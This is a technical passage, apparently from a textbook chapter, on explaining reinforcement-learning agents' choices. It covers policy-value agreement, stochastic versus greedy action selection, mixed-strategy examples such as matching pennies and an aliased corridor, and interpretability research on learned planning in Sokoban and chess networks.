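The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. At the junction, baselines of 10 and 1,000 would therefore push the policy in the same direction on average, although the larger one would make single updates much noisier. A critic used only as a baseline affects how smoothly the robot learns more than what it learns. PPO's advantage estimates usually include the critic's value for a later state, so an error in that value can favour the wrong action. SAC's critic has the most influence of the three because SAC uses its action values to improve the policy.

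Even SAC's critic explains how training shaped the robot's policy, but not how the policy produced today's turn. The saved critic is also only the last of many versions, and earlier ones guided most of the training.

The policy and the critic may share layers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that sharing saves computation but can cause interference, because the actor needs features for choosing actions and the critic needs features for predicting returns. Suppose a shared layer detects an obstacle on the right, which lowers both the logit for right and the critic's value for the junction. An explanation of the turn should then include the obstacle detector, but still not the critic's value. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin and McInroe, 2025) found that when the two networks are separate, the actor tends to specialise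 in information relevant to the action, and the critic in information about value and how the environment changes.

### How often the policy and the values agree

If the policy often prefers actions with lower values, then "it chose the most valuable action" isn't even a good summary of its behaviour. A developer can check this in four steps:

1. Record a sample of states that the agent visits.
2. Find the policy's most probable action in each state.
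3. Estimate the value of every action there, preferably with forced-action rollouts, since critics often rank actions badly.
4. Calculate how often the most probable action also has the highest estimated value.

Errors in the estimates lower this rate. Suppose left is truly better than right by 1, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates would then put the two turns in the wrong order 24% of the time, and a policy that always preferred the better turn would seem to disagree with its values in about that share of such states. With a gap of 8, this would almost never happen, so the developer should report the rate separately for small and large gaps.

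If the action-value estimates are accurate and still disagree with the policy, the policy does not prefer the best action in that state. Training may have stopped too early, or an entropy bonus may have drawn the robot towards places with more choices. The network may also be unable to do better. *Greedy Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that a policy, depending on its form, is unlikely to be able to return a highest-valued action in every state.

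Agreement between a policy and its action values is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the policy may choose the highest-valued action for another reason. The robot that follows the corridor lights would agree with its action values in every recorded state where the lights were on and left was better, even though it went left because of the lights. High agreement means that action values predict the policy's choices in states like the recorded ones, not that they produce those choices.

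Published comparisons are rare and fall slightly short of this test. *Adaptive actuation of magnetic soft robots using deep reinforcement learning* (2022) reports that the actor chose the action with the critic's highest value in most cases. In one exception, the actor changed the magnetic field by 0.3 millitesla along one axis and −0.3 along the other, while the critic's value was highest at about −0.15 and −0.3, which is the opposite direction on the first axis. The paper adds that actor-critic methods do not guarantee a match.

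*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) reports contradictions between AlphaZero's policy and value outputs. In some positions in ordinary tic-tac-toe, the policy output picked the winning move while the value output predicted a loss. An explanation based on that value would make no sense, even though the move was right. The program as a whole played optimally, so its results did not reveal the problem.

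The researchers also turned the values into a second policy, π_v, by taking a softmax over the value of the position each move leads to. The KL divergence between AlphaZero's search-based policy and π_v averaged 1.41 in tic-tac-toe on a 4 × 4 board and 0.975 in Connect Four. These figures come from positions chosen to be difficult. The researchers made AlphaZero play its least favoured moves and kept the endgame positions where its value error was large.

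Two policies can have a high divergence and still prefer the same move. Suppose a Connect Four player has seven legal moves, one that wins (value 1) and six that lead to a draw (value 0). The softmax of these values, π_v, gives the winning move a probability of only 0.31. A policy that always plays the winning move has a divergence of ln(1/0.31) = 1.17 from π_v, more than the average that Grupen and colleagues measured, even though both policies rank that move first.

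Changes to training can reduce the mismatch. When Grupen and colleagues made AlphaZero choose some of its training moves from π_v, and also trained it on mirrored and rotated positions, the divergence fell to 0.327 in tic-tac-toe and 0.425 in Connect Four.

### Explaining the distribution and explaining the draw

Suppose the policy network gives left a probability of 0.51 and right a probability of 0.49, and the robot turns left. A user who asks why may want to know why the network gave the two turns almost equal probabilities, which is explained by the robot's input and its training. Or the user may want to know why the robot turned left this time, which is explained by the random number used to choose the turn. If the robot turns right the next time it is in the same state, the input and the network can't explain the difference, because neither has changed.

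The quantity −log₂ π(a|s) measures, in bits, how much of the choice the network left to chance. One bit corresponds to a fair coin toss.

| Action taken | Probability | Left to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Left, almost certain | 0.999 | 0.001 bits |
| Left at the junction | 0.731 | 0.45 bits |
| Left, almost even | 0.51 | 0.97 bits |
| Right at the junction | 0.269 | 1.89 bits |
| Waiting at the junction | 0.000245 | 12 bits |

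Explaining the action distribution explains nearly all of the choice when one action is almost certain. But if turning left and turning right are almost equally likely, random sampling decides between them. A dashboard that lists the advantages of turning left then gives a made-up reason for the choice, because it would have listed the advantages of turning right if right had been sampled.

The policy may give the two turns equal probability because they are equally good, because the robot has never seen the state before, or because the best policy requires choosing randomly between them. In the last case, action values don't explain the probabilities, let alone the robot's choice.

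### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, Anna and Ben each show heads or tails at the same time. Anna wins 1 from Ben if the coins match and loses 1 to him if they differ. If Ben shows heads with probability q, Anna's action values are 2q − 1 for heads and 1 − 2q for tails. At equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both show heads half the time, so both of Anna's action values are 0.

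These values are consistent with any policy, since Anna would earn the same average of 0 against this opponent even by always showing heads. She should mix heads and tails because a predictable player is easy to beat. If she showed heads 60% of the time, Ben could always show tails and win 0.2 per round on average.

The failure is clearer when the equilibrium is uneven. Suppose Anna wins 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads. Both players should now show heads with probability 1/3. Anna's action values are again equal:

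- Heads: 3 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 1/3
- Tails: −1 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 1/3

Anna's best policy shows tails twice as often as heads, although the two actions have equal value and heads carries the larger prize. Someone who read action values from the log-probabilities with α = 1 would conclude that tails is better by ln 2 = 0.69. Explaining the mixture requires comparing whole policies. If Anna showed heads half the time, Ben could always show tails, and Anna's average payoff would fall from 1/3 to 0.

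*Policy Gradient Methods* gives bluffing in poker as an example of optimal play that mixes two actions with specific probabilities. A player who explains one bluff by its higher expected winnings may be wrong, because at equilibrium bluffing and not bluffing with that hand can have the same expected winnings.

### A corridor where every place looks the same

A policy that mixes actions can be the best one even without an opponent. In an example from *Policy Gradient Methods*, an agent starts at the left end of a corridor with three positions and a goal to the right of the third. Each step gives a reward of −1. The actions "left" and "right" work as expected in the first and third positions, though moving left from the first position leaves the agent where it is. In the second position they are swapped, so "right" moves the agent left. The agent cannot tell the positions apart, so it has to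 use the same probabilities in all three.

An agent that always chooses "right" moves back and forth between the first two positions forever. One that always chooses "left" never leaves the first. If p is the probability of "right", writing out the value of each position and solving the three equations gives the value of the start:

V(start) = −2(2 − p) / (p(1 − p))

The expected return from the start state is highest when the policy chooses "right" with probability p = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59, where it is about −11.7 (the chapter gives −11.6). An ε-greedy agent based on action values, with ε = 0.1, has to choose one action 95% of the time, so its expected return is about −44 if it favours "right" and −82 if it favours "left".

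The table shows the action values at each position under the best policy, calculated from the same equations:

| Position | "Right" | "Left" | Average visits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −10.9 | −12.7 | 5.8 |
| Second | −12.7 | −6.1 | 4.1 |
| Third | −1.0 | −10.9 | 1.7 |
| Average, weighted by visits | −10.1 | −10.1 | |

Someone who knows the agent's position could use these values to say which action is better there. In the second position, "right" is worse by 6.5, yet the agent picks it 59% of the time. An explanation based on the values would describe this as a serious mistake, even though the policy is the best one available to an agent that can't see where it is.

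A critic with the same limited view as the agent doesn't help either. If it learned the averages in the last row, it would rate both actions at −10.1. This tie follows from the policy gradient theorem. By this theorem, the gradient of performance is proportional to the action values times the gradients of the probabilities, summed over actions and weighted by how often the agent visits each state. With one shared probability, this reduces to the weighted gap between the values of "right" and "left", which must be zero at the best p. The policy uses 0.59 because the positions look the same to the agent and any other probability makes the trip longer.

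### Sampling in training, the likeliest action in use

Some developers train an agent that samples its actions at random from its output probabilities, then deploy it to always take the most probable action. Chance then plays no part in the choice, so "left had the highest probability" fully explains the selection step. But the deployed policy differs from the one evaluated during training, so developers have to recheck any value estimates.

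In the earlier lobby example, one door has an action value of 14 and the other 8. If the robot samples its actions and takes the better door with probability 0.51, a right turn at the junction is worth about 9.05. If it always takes the likelier door, the right turn is worth 11.7. If the two probabilities were swapped, the same change would reduce the right turn's value from about 8.95 to 6.3. Shifting two percentage points of probability from one door to the other therefore changes the right turn's value by only about 0.1 when the robot samples, but by 5.4 when it always takes the likelier door.

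Always taking the most likely action can ruin a policy that depends on choosing randomly among actions. In the corridor, the most likely action is "right", so the agent would never reach the goal. In the uneven version of matching pennies, Anna would always show tails, and Ben could win every round by showing heads.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

A faithful explanation of the distribution has to describe what happens inside the policy network. Researchers have made the most progress on this in Sokoban, a puzzle where an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

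Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent plans despite having no built-in model of the game for simulating moves. They define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on them. The agent's network has a memory that stores 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of three layers, and it updates this memory three times before every move.

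They started with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict information from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each could also predict "never". The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, which suggests that the network itself had computed this information. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

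The agent also changed its routes in ways that looked like evaluation. In some levels, it first formed an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate as the network kept computing.

To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the memory along the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

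| Route changed | Success with the probe's patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own, by layer | 95%, 90%, 99% | 34%, 30%, 28% |
| A box's, by layer | 56%, 73%, 81% | 32%, 31%, 4% |

The first-layer comparison for boxes is weak because success with random patterns varied widely. In the third layer, the effect is clear for both kinds of route.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler form of the plan in another DRC agent. The agent's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, the researchers could read parts of the planned routes directly. For example, a channel might have high numbers on the squares where the agent intends to push a box to the right. Erasing what these 59 channels remembered from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%,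 compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%.

Changing the channels for agent movement redirected the agent in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for interventions using probes. The researchers conclude that probes also pick up activations that merely accompany the plan. A probe can therefore predict a policy's behaviour well without reliably identifying its causes.

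They also traced how the network builds a plan. It extends routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative numbers that spread back along a dead-end route and erase it. When there are two routes for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

This mechanism explains the agent's choices differently from action values. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, so a shorter route has a higher value, and the agent usually takes it. But the path channels don't appear to record this penalty. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the network finishes building that route first. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by placing two unfinished routes in the agent's memory, one of 13 steps and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer route. When the longer route was missing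 three squares and the shorter one was missing two, the agent took the shorter one.

"The agent chose this route because it gives a higher return" would therefore misdescribe how the agent decided, even though the route does give a higher return in most levels. The critic may even depend on the plan, since the researchers think its value output probably counts the active squares in the path channels.

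A plan of this kind shows the user the later moves, which neither the policy's probabilities nor the critic's total reveals. Unlike a simulation, it can also show whether the network had already chosen those moves and which routes it had considered and rejected. It does not show how much reward is at stake, so a dashboard would still need value estimates to show how much a decision matters.

### How far the finding extends

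Taufeeque and colleagues found the same structures in four more DRC agents they trained separately. They still can't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, and 21 channels have no clear meaning. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

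Later work has begun to examine other designs and tasks. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports planning-like behaviour in recurrent agents that search for food and avoid predators in a simulated world they can only partly see. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares Sokoban agents with and without memory between moves. Agents with memory performed best with two to four layers per move, while those without it benefited from more. Examining a recurrent agent one move at a time may therefore miss planning that the agent spreads over several moves.

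In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied a larger network, the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, without its usual search. They replaced the network's activations on single squares and measured how its output changed. In certain positions, the squares where pieces would land in later moves had an unusually large effect, which is evidence that the network was using information about later moves to choose its current one.

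But a network can look ahead and still not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated these analyses on puzzles where the chess network seemed to lose the correct solution, and argues that learned preferences for certain moves can override its look-ahead. A developer who finds a plan to go left in the junction robot's network still has to change that plan and see whether the robot turns right.
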